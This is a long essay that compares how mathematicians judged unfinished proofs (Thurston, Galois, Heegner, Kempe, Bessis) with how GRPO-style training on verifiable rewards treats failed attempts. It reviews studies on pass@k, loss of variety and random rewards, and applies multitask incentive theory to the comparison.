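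In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston replied that he had a complete proof, had put great effort into checking it, and had explained the details to the few people willing to go through them. His broader complaint was that Jaffe and Quinn still measured progress by counting theorems. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics. He compared the usual view to that of a beginner with a new computer who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds that a list of answers wasn't what they wanted. He added that he did not want weaker standards of proof.

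Thurston's main evidence came from his own career, starting with foliations, which divide a space into layers, a little like those of an onion. He began working on them as a graduate student, when they were fashionable, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that established exactly which spaces have a foliation. He published at least the most important of these theorems in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid foliations because he was leaving so little to prove. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying it, and Thurston moved on as well.

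He thought the field still had good questions. One problem was that he had written in the usual formidable style, for readers with a background that hardly anybody had, so newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. The other was that he had assumed people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit for.

Later work supports him on the first point. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that the introduction to his 1976 paper, which supposedly killed the field, called for more research using his predecessors' geometric methods. Gaël Meigniez has since returned to Thurston's ideas and found unexpected results, including that Sergei Novikov's well-known 1965 theorem about foliations in three dimensions has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

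This case doesn't fit Jaffe and Quinn's argument neatly, because the theorems that left the area dead had published proofs. But the mechanism they describe explains it quite well. People left because there seemed to be no credit left to earn, which can happen when somebody claims too much without proof or proves too much too quickly.

Thurston took a different approach with three-dimensional spaces. Every couple of months he sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and in them he tried to convey how he actually thought. He concentrated on definitions and background, and was slow to publish proofs of all the theorems he knew how to prove, partly so that other people could find and publish their own. They did, and some of those proofs led to new mathematics. He also correctly predicted that extending his own proof would not settle the full geometrization conjecture,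 which covers all three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it with Ricci flow, a process Richard Hamilton had introduced for gradually reshaping a space.

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that Thurston was generalising from an extraordinary talent. The strongest mathematicians can extract what is valuable from a sketchy paper and discard the errors, but most people depend on the written literature, especially those who work far from the main centres or come to a subject decades later. Thurston had pointed out how quickly experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. Wiles later repaired the proof, which showed that the experts had been right about the strategy but too quick to believe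 that the proof was complete.

Thurston's account is one person's comparison of two episodes, and the fields differed in more than how he wrote about them. His essay has nevertheless become a standard authority on how mathematics works. *As Thurston Says* examines the hundreds of articles that cite the essay and argues against drawing general conclusions from isolated remarks by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable.

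### What the stories can prove

In March 1831, while still waiting for Poisson's report, Galois complained in a letter to the president of the Academy, reprinted by APMEP, that his research had so far met roughly the same fate as that of the circle-squarers. These were amateurs who sent in supposed solutions to the ancient problem of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. The Academy had received so many that in 1775 it resolved to stop examining them. Biographers have ignored the circle-squarers, but any estimate of how often a strict academy turned away something valuable would have to include their manuscripts too.

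The famous examples of unproved ideas that turned out to be right are subject to survivorship bias, because people mostly forget the ones that turned out to be wrong. These few cases are about what one would expect whether strict reviewers had wrongly rejected one unfinished idea in ten or one in ten thousand, so they can't show how often this happens.

Even the mathematicians in the debate who argue for strict standards of proof tend to leave out the failures. Hirsch, a mathematician at Berkeley, complains that respected colleagues have wasted a lot of other people's time by announcing solutions to famous problems, lecturing on them widely and eventually admitting they were wrong, but he doesn't name any of them. The failed instincts that are remembered usually belong to people who were famous for other reasons. Henri Poincaré announced in 1900 that a simple measurement was enough to recognise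 a three-dimensional sphere, and in 1904 he published a counterexample. Historians remember the mistake largely because the corrected version became the Poincaré conjecture.

The bias also works in the other direction. Galois's memoir survived because a loyal friend kept his papers for eleven years and found a good mathematician willing to read them. If others had equally good ideas but no such friend, they are missing from the record as well. We therefore can't tell from these stories whether strict review does a lot of harm or only a little.

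The cases also differ in how strongly they bear on strictness. Heegner's is the clearest example of harm from it, since specialists set aside an essentially correct proof for well over a decade. Galois's is weaker evidence. Poisson had left open the possibility of reconsidering the work, and Neumann argues that another young mathematician might have rewritten the memoir and become famous. The Academy had also lost an earlier version in 1830, which had nothing to do with standards of proof. *A Social History of the "Galois Affair"* (2010) looks for further reasons in how mathematicians of the time practised and learned algebra. Kempe's case favours stricter review, because a stricter reader in 1879 might have caught the mistake eleven years before Heawood did. Kempe's idea lasted because it was in print, where Heawood could find both the error and the part that worked.

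### How good judges recognised unfinished work

The cases are more useful as evidence of how people judged unfinished work well. Knowing the subject helped. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had published on substitutions, the rearrangements central to Galois's method, and in 1829 he took Galois's first papers seriously enough to plan a report on them to the Academy. But Cauchy left France after the revolution of 1830, and Galois's later memoir went to Poisson, who seldom worked on algebra.

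Specialist knowledge also lets a judge separate a claim from the argument for it, as Poisson did with the lemma. The same distinction would have helped Heegner, whose critics had a fair objection to one step in his proof but took years to ask whether the theorem depended on it.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an error in a proof is a slip or undermines the central idea. Hirsch reports that by 1981 an independent checker had gone through about 40% of the 400 key pages of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem and corrected 15 errors, and that another error turned up in 1984. Appel and Haken replied that they had repaired every error within two weeks and that such mistakes did not threaten the proof. Hirsch was not sure that this counted as a proof in the usual sense. Appel and Haken turned out to be right, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check a later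 version of the argument. But Kempe's proof had also looked safe for years before it was refuted by a specific map on which its two color swaps interfered with each other.

The best judges usually tried the idea out. Hardy proved some of Ramanujan's formulas before he decided what to make of the rest. He could test a sample because the letter contained many separate claims. Heawood used the chains from a flawed proof to prove a new theorem. Liouville wrote about 25 pages of notes on Galois, wrote out a proof of the step that Galois had not had time to complete, and lectured on the theory. Joseph Serret, who attended the lectures, praised Galois highly in an 1849 textbook but made clear in a footnote that he did not yet fully understand him.

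## What a pass-or-fail reward does to an unfinished idea

Percy Heawood could discard Kempe's proof and keep the chains, but training with verifiable rewards usually has no step for separating a useful idea from a failed attempt. The verifier scores only the final answer, and the training algorithm applies that score to every token in the attempt, including any good lemma. The effect on the lemma depends largely on how the model's other attempts at the same problem turned out.

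### One training step

Most RLVR now uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. Older algorithms needed a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO gets this baseline with less computation by comparing the model's attempts at a problem with one another.

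The model writes a group of *G* attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. The update makes them more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and advantages further from zero produce larger changes. Developers usually also limit how far one update can move a token's probability, a technique called clipping.

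Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. One attempt proves the right lemma but never reaches an answer, one is nonsense, and the other six go wrong in ordinary ways. All eight get a reward of 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from this problem, even from the attempt that proved the lemma.

Suppose one of those six attempts guesses the right answer. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. The guess gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. The update therefore gives the half-proof the same negative weight as the nonsense, and gives the lucky guess a positive weight seven times as large.

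| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

As Lambert explains, the numbers at the extremes are large because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A half-proof's penalty depends on how well the rest of the group did and is largest when the other seven attempts succeed. It would be the same whether the attempt contained nine tenths of a proof or none. The original version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a long half-proof is penalized less than each token in a one-line wrong answer, but only because the half-proof is longer.

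Groups with no successes are most common on the hardest problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about 66% of the time, and at 1%, about 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems are at the edge of the model's ability, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts during one training run and found that 69% had no effect because all four rewards were the same. That run used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so in many of those groups all four attempts probably succeeded.

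The same paper proposes giving every failure a fixed penalty, so that the model still changes when every attempt in a group fails. It proves that, on average, the penalty raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group will succeed. But the half-proof now gets the same penalty as the other seven attempts.

### A safe route and a deep route

An unfinished idea may also be more useful on later problems than on the one that prompted it. Suppose a model can approach a problem in two ways. A routine calculation succeeds 30% of the time. A new construction succeeds only 5% of the time, but working it out would raise the model's success rate on ten later problems from 10% to 50%, even if it fails on the first one.

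Over all eleven problems, the safe route yields an average of 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.3 solutions, and the deep route yields 0.05 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.05. But if the reward depends only on the first attempt, the ten later problems don't count, and the safe route's average reward is 0.30, six times the deep route's 0.05. If the model uses each route half the time and the group is large, the average advantage is about +0.33 for safe attempts and −0.33 for deep ones. Each update makes the deep route rarer, leaving fewer chances to find out that it works.

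Most of the deep route's value comes from attempts that fail. If the construction helped on later problems only when the first attempt succeeded, the deep route would produce 1.25 solutions on average, slightly fewer than the safe route.

A mathematician who took the deep route and failed would still have her notes, and she could publish the lemma as a smaller theorem. In ordinary RLVR, each attempt starts without notes from earlier ones and can affect another attempt only by changing the model. The verifier also grades each attempt only on the assigned problem, so the model can't get credit for solving an easier one instead.

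### Whether training widens what a model can solve

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether real models lose good ideas in this way. Most of the argument is about pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When *k* is in the hundreds, pass@*k* roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%. Training raises the first to 90% and reduces the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

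Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Training one model increased both the number of problems it nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

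On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@*k* at every *k* they tested.

Some of the base models' correct answers could have been guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach it by bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear AIME case.

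Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, thought guessing mattered much more. They proposed CoT-Pass@*K*, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning (chain of thought) are correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and answers in forms that the model had not trained on.

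These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues asked whether the base model had at least one sound solution, and they could check only a few dozen problems by hand. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning several times and confirmed some of its grades by hand. Their grading also required the reasoning to be complete, so a correct but terse solution might have failed. Guessing doesn't explain the coding results well, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But the coding results are also mixed, because Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a coding benchmark.

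#### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. A model can therefore learn something new even as the total number of problems it can solve falls, which Yue and colleagues' conclusion had seemed to rule out.

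Their explanation uses the formula for pass@*k*. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the model's success rate on the problem is probably near 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favours. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

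They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, giving each failure a reward of −1 and not subtracting the mean reward as GRPO does. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. That is a little surprising, because the training makes every failed attempt less likely, including any that contain good ideas. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of the model's habitual failures raises the probability of unusual approaches.

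Chen and colleagues used a single training set and models of around 7 billion parameters, and some of the benchmark changes are small. With ordinary GRPO, for example, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

#### Loss of variety

The usual training objective adds up the probability of all correct solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that how this probability is divided among them makes no difference to the objective. A model that always gives the same correct proof scores as well as one that alternates between five. In practice, solutions that are already common appear in more of the groups sampled during training, so they receive more reinforcement.

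Uncommon solutions can disappear altogether. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studied problems that a base model solves so rarely that a small group of attempts may not include a success. Ordinary GRPO lost many of these solutions, but they were preserved when the model was kept close to its original behaviour on problems where solutions were at risk.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that training made the openings of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers much less varied. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model only 3.2. The trained model almost always began with "Alright, I have this problem". Different opening words don't necessarily lead to different ideas, but the opening did affect accuracy. Making the base model start with "Alright" produced 35% of the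 improvement that training had produced on 120 AIME problems.

They also combined the two models. The base model wrote most of each solution, and the trained model supplied a token only where the two preferred different ones, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training, which had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the loss of variety was therefore unnecessary, at least in this model, although running both models at once takes too much compute to be a practical remedy.

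#### Finishing what the base model starts

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. These starting models already wrote long reasoning before they answered, unlike most of the base models in the earlier dispute. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts.

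Under tight length limits, 82% of the change after training came from models finishing more of their attempts. With higher limits, the starting models closed most of the gap with the trained models without further training. Where the starting models already finished nearly all their attempts, training made them answer correctly more often. It added very few newly solvable problems, at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent gains held up after more attempts or a closer reading.

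One of Yang's smaller checks is the closest evidence on what happens to unfinished ideas. On a sample of problems that the trained model got right more often than the starting model, a language model identified the step that separated right solutions from wrong ones. All 26 steps it found also appeared in the starting model's attempts. For 17 of them, the starting model's wrong attempts stated the right step but did not carry it through.

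On this evidence, training taught the models to finish ideas they already had, which is useful and roughly what we should expect a reward for finished answers to teach. But the check covered few problems and was limited to steps missing from one model, so it provides little evidence about valuable ideas that neither model could finish. The models in these studies also have at most 32 billion parameters, so results on open problems are better evidence of what the leading models can do.

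### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

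A random reward doesn't depend on whether an idea is good, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. One explanation is that clipping tends to amplify the model's existing habits, which in this case included solving problems by writing code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems the model was unlikely to have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains, which also supports this explanation.

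*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly disputes both explanations. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and that its own experiments used training data that did not overlap with the Qwen model's. Gupta and Joshi report its view that stronger models benefit more. They consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings.

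*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the starting model more directly. The study trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on identical attempts with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of the model's general training, and the later one from shortly after its developers had switched to a more selective set of data. When the attempts came from the earlier version, it gained an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later version gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

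The prompt mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In one run, accuracy on real questions still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

The best runs improved far more than the average. In the experiment with identical attempts, one run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the group's average gain was 4.5 points. Choosing the best of 16 runs by test score also reintroduces information about the correct answers. Still, these experiments make it hard to treat a higher benchmark score alone as evidence that the reward has taught a model which ideas are good.

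### Whether the written reasoning matters

The half-proof example assumes that a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model.

They used two measures. For the first, they cut off the reasoning at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If it already gave the same answer with the same confidence near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning had little effect. For the second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, to see whether it was clear enough for that model to identify an answer without the original question.

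After RLVR, the reasoning influenced the answer less on 19 of the 40 tasks and was less clear on 17. On a task that involved rearranging matrices, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to vague plans. On tasks where the reasoning scored poorly on both measures, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar or better accuracy. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

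This is another way to lose a good lemma. If the model does not use its written reasoning, rewarding the answer does little to favour sound reasoning over unsound. Many of these tasks may be too easy to need written reasoning, though, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a long proof. Yu and colleagues also found two fairly simple ways to improve both measures. One was a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning beforehand. The other was adding the measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy.

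Wen and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in mathematics. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. That share fell steadily but slowly.

### How an unfinished idea can earn reward indirectly

The example with eight attempts makes RLVR look worse than it is, because it covers only one group. Training maximizes the average reward over thousands of problems. A useful lemma can appear in a failed attempt and still become more common if attempts that contain it succeed more often than attempts that don't.

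Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for sound reasoning. Suppose that a fraction *p* of attempts reason soundly, that sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α, and that unsound ones reach it with a lower probability β. If the group is large and contains both successes and failures, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, even if most sound attempts fail.

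The same formula works for a lemma, because the algebra doesn't depend on the reasoning being sound. Suppose half of a large group's attempts use the lemma, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. The average advantage is about +0.35 with the lemma and −0.35 without it. GRPO pushes down the 60% of lemma attempts that fail, but it pushes up the successful ones by more in total. For the same reason, GRPO also reinforces a bad habit if it makes right answers more likely, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

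This partly answers the example of the safe and deep routes. Suppose the ten later problems are also in the training set, and the model tries the new construction in a tenth of its attempts at them. If those attempts succeed 50% of the time and the others 10%, the construction has an average advantage of about +1.04 on each problem. The model can learn the construction from the later problems and keep using the safe route on the first, which would be the best policy.

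Experiments on small models support the idea that training on one problem can help with another. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers excluded every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, or a longer form built on it, from training. The trained model still learned to produce these forms, first the short one and then the longer ones that reuse it. The base model could also write such expressions, but even with 512 times as many attempts, it very rarely matched them to the right puzzles.

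*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine two skills into a new one if the model already had both. The trained model stayed ahead of the original even with 512 attempts per problem, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues tested. When the model lacked sufficient component skills, training only made it more likely to produce solutions it already had. In one such case, a model that had memorised the combined task caught up with its trained version with 32 attempts per problem.

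An idea gets the indirect reward only if some attempts that use it succeed during training, because α and β are both zero if every attempt fails. The idea also has to fit inside a single attempt at one of the problems it helps with. If the construction took so much work that the model had to develop it on the first problem and carry it over to the other ten, the formula would give no credit for that work.

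Longer tasks can relax the second requirement. If one attempt covered all eleven problems and the reward were the number solved, the deep route would earn an average of 5.05 and the safe route 1.3. *Composition-RL* (2026) took a small step in this direction by joining existing problems into single prompts, and reports higher pass@*k* at every model size it tested. But the models' answers did not become much longer, so this is stronger evidence for combining problems than for long projects.

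The reward on a long task also has to be obtainable. If the model had to solve all eleven problems to earn one pass, and its chances on each were independent, the deep route would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. It would still succeed far more often than the safe route, but nearly every group of eight attempts would contain only failures, and the model would learn nothing from either route under GRPO.

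## Where the comparison between referee and verifier holds and where it fails

A mathematician with two years left on her contract faces much the same choice as a model that can take a safe route or a deep one, because the safe route is more likely to give her a paper in time for her next job application. The comparison between peer review and training with verifiable rewards rests on four pairs of corresponding parts.

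| In mathematics | In RLVR | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Attempt | The visible end of a mostly hidden process |
| Referee | Verifier | Gives a verdict on the finished product |
| Acceptance | Reward of 1 | Goes only to complete work |
| Career | Training update | Makes successful kinds of work more common |

A mathematician's paper corresponds fairly well to a model's attempt at a problem. In *The Branch and the Wish*, Vishnoi observes that nobody cites the moment when a mathematician's confusion becomes more precise, and that proofs count because other people can see them. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the countable "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is human understanding. But a mathematician still knows her lemma after her paper is rejected, whereas a training update can make a model less likely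 to produce the lemma from a failed attempt again.

Referees and verifiers differ in the feedback they can give. A referee who gets stuck can ask the author a question, while an answer matcher only returns a number. Lean falls in between, because it reports which goals still need a proof.

Acceptance and reward both require complete work, although only the mathematician has the option of turning a lemma into a smaller paper.

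Career incentives and training updates both shape later work, but mathematicians can adapt to the rule before they submit anything, while an update can only strengthen or weaken something the model has already done. Hiring committees also choose among people without changing them much. A few stubborn mathematicians can therefore keep an unfashionable approach alive for decades if somebody employs them, whereas in a single model the same approach has to survive every update.

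### When paying for one task hurts another

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced it with the argument over whether to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

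In the model, a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills and *t*₂ into higher-order thinking. The school sees only a test score, *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays a wage of α*x* + β, so β is the fixed part and α is the strength of the incentive. The two efforts are worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the school and cost the teacher *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The teacher does more of the measured task until the cost of a little more equals α. Nobody pays for the other task, so the teacher stops when more of it would become a burden. If the teacher does some of both, the best α for the school and the teacher together is

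$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of doing a little more of each task, and *r* is the teacher's aversion to risk. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring. *C*₁₂, the crucial term, measures how much harder one task gets when the teacher does more of the other. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes and α should be lower, and if it is negative, they are complements and α should be higher.

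Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, each unit of either effort is worth 1 to the school, and the teacher's cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + c\,t_1t_2 - t_1 - t_2.$$

The last two terms mean that the teacher enjoys doing some of both tasks without extra pay. The tasks are substitutes when *c* is 0.5 and complements when it is −0.5.

| α | Substitutes: measured effort | Substitutes: unmeasured effort | Complements: measured effort | Complements: unmeasured effort |
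|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

If the two kinds of effort are substitutes, a school that pays the full value of basic skills gets no higher-order thinking, and the best α is 0.5. If they are complements, a stronger incentive increases both, and the best α is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself.

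In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the builder finds both equally tiring, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. But the result depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus, and to divide that work as the homeowner prefers.

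Employers can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that one worker should do the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and another should do the rest.

A model in training has no equivalent of a fixed wage. If training rewards only correct answers, unmeasured work persists through the model's original habits, any terms developers add to the training objective to preserve those habits, and the work's contribution to correct answers. When an attempt has a length limit, exploring an idea that will help only on later problems leaves less room to finish the answer, so exploring and answering are substitutes. Across the whole training set they can be complements, because a construction that raises the success rate on other problems earns reward there.

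### Hard theorems as evidence of new ideas

Proving theorems usually helped human mathematicians develop concepts, and vice versa. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argues that this is why rewarding theorems worked, and that AI is ending the arrangement. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, begins with his own career.

He thinks his most innovative work is a preprint he never submitted to a journal. It is about Garside categories, a framework from a specialised area of group theory. The main theorem took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the language that made it easy to state, especially Definitions 2.4 and 9.3.

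Bessis used Definition 9.3 as the key ingredient in another paper, where he proved the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. That theorem made his reputation. He calls the David who proved it a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician. The theorem's fame is presumably one reason other people took the definitions seriously.

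Bessis says that mathematicians have lived by an "honor code" under which definitions are worth nothing, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He thinks the code made careers easier to judge fairly and helped protect the field from nepotism. The code also worked because proof is so difficult for people that they could make progress only by patiently building concepts. A solution to a big conjecture was therefore a "cryptographic proof" that its author had made a conceptual advance. Such a solution was hard to fake, and a committee could recognise it without judging the concept directly.

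Good definitions also depend on problems. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who says he cares most about definitions but that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Mathematicians have to find problems that need a new concept.

Easily produced machine proofs break this link because a machine may be able to prove a theorem without producing a concept that anyone else can use. Bessis expects many of these proofs to come from what he calls the Overhang, results that are within reach of the existing literature but that nobody has noticed. A mathematician typically reads a few hundred of the millions of papers in a career, while a language model can train on all of them. Soon after Bessis had the idea in Definition 9.3, he discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language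 model might have found the resemblance while he was still unsure where his work was leading, and reached the result before him.

#### A proof that nobody wanted to tidy up

Bessis's main example involves a theorem that mathematicians had already accepted. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for her work on how densely equal spheres can fill space in 8 and 24 dimensions. The community behind Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, was partway through a multi-year project to formalise this work. In early 2026 the start-up Math Inc drew on the project's insights, went silent, and then announced a complete 200,000-line formalisation.

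Lean could check the proof, but the proof's code had no clear structure that people could reuse. A library needs general definitions that later proofs can build on. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who works on formalisation, calls producing them "canonization" and describes it as extremely difficult and time-consuming. Math Inc had already taken the credit for the first formalisation, so little reward was left for anyone who did that work. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, advised young people to choose less shiny projects that AI companies were less likely to destroy.

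This is the same problem with credit that Jaffe and Quinn described, except that Math Inc had completed its proof and the famous topologist in their example had not. Bessis once caused a similar problem for his own work. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of his last invited conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so.

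Bessis also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof published in November 2026 came with a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean.

### Whether the link has really broken

Some readers disagreed in the comments on Bessis's essay. One, a computer scientist, wrote that some statements take months or years to prove even when the definitions are in place. Calling proof the easy part seemed circular to this reader, since a proof is easy only once you have it. Bessis replied that the right concepts for such proofs may still be missing, although he accepted that some subjects are more computational. His reply is hard to refute, because any hard proof might turn out to be easy with concepts that nobody has invented yet.

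Another reader argued that an AI would also need the right concepts to prove a very difficult theorem, so hard theorems would still be a good measure. Math Inc's formalisation is consistent with this, because Viazovska's published proof had already supplied the concepts. Bessis answered that he had never said only humans could build concepts, but that current systems were extremely poor at canonization. Both could be right, because a machine could invent an important concept but use it only inside a proof that nobody can read, especially if its reward depends only on whether the proof is correct.

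A reader who had used GPT-5.4 to solve several long-standing questions found its proofs no less useful than those in a typical paper, since human authors rarely explain where their ideas came from either. The reader suggested training models to write a formal proof and a readable one together. Another model would try to translate the readable proof into Lean, and the score would be higher if the translation was quick and the readable proof was short. This would measure part of the task that is now unmeasured, although a short, easily translated proof could still lack an illuminating idea.

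A mathematics professor doubted that the honor code was as widespread as Bessis claimed, because the very good mathematicians they knew seemed to care more about what people contributed to their community. Bessis replied that many mathematicians do value teaching and exposition but still defer to hard theorems when they hire.

### Who should decide what counts

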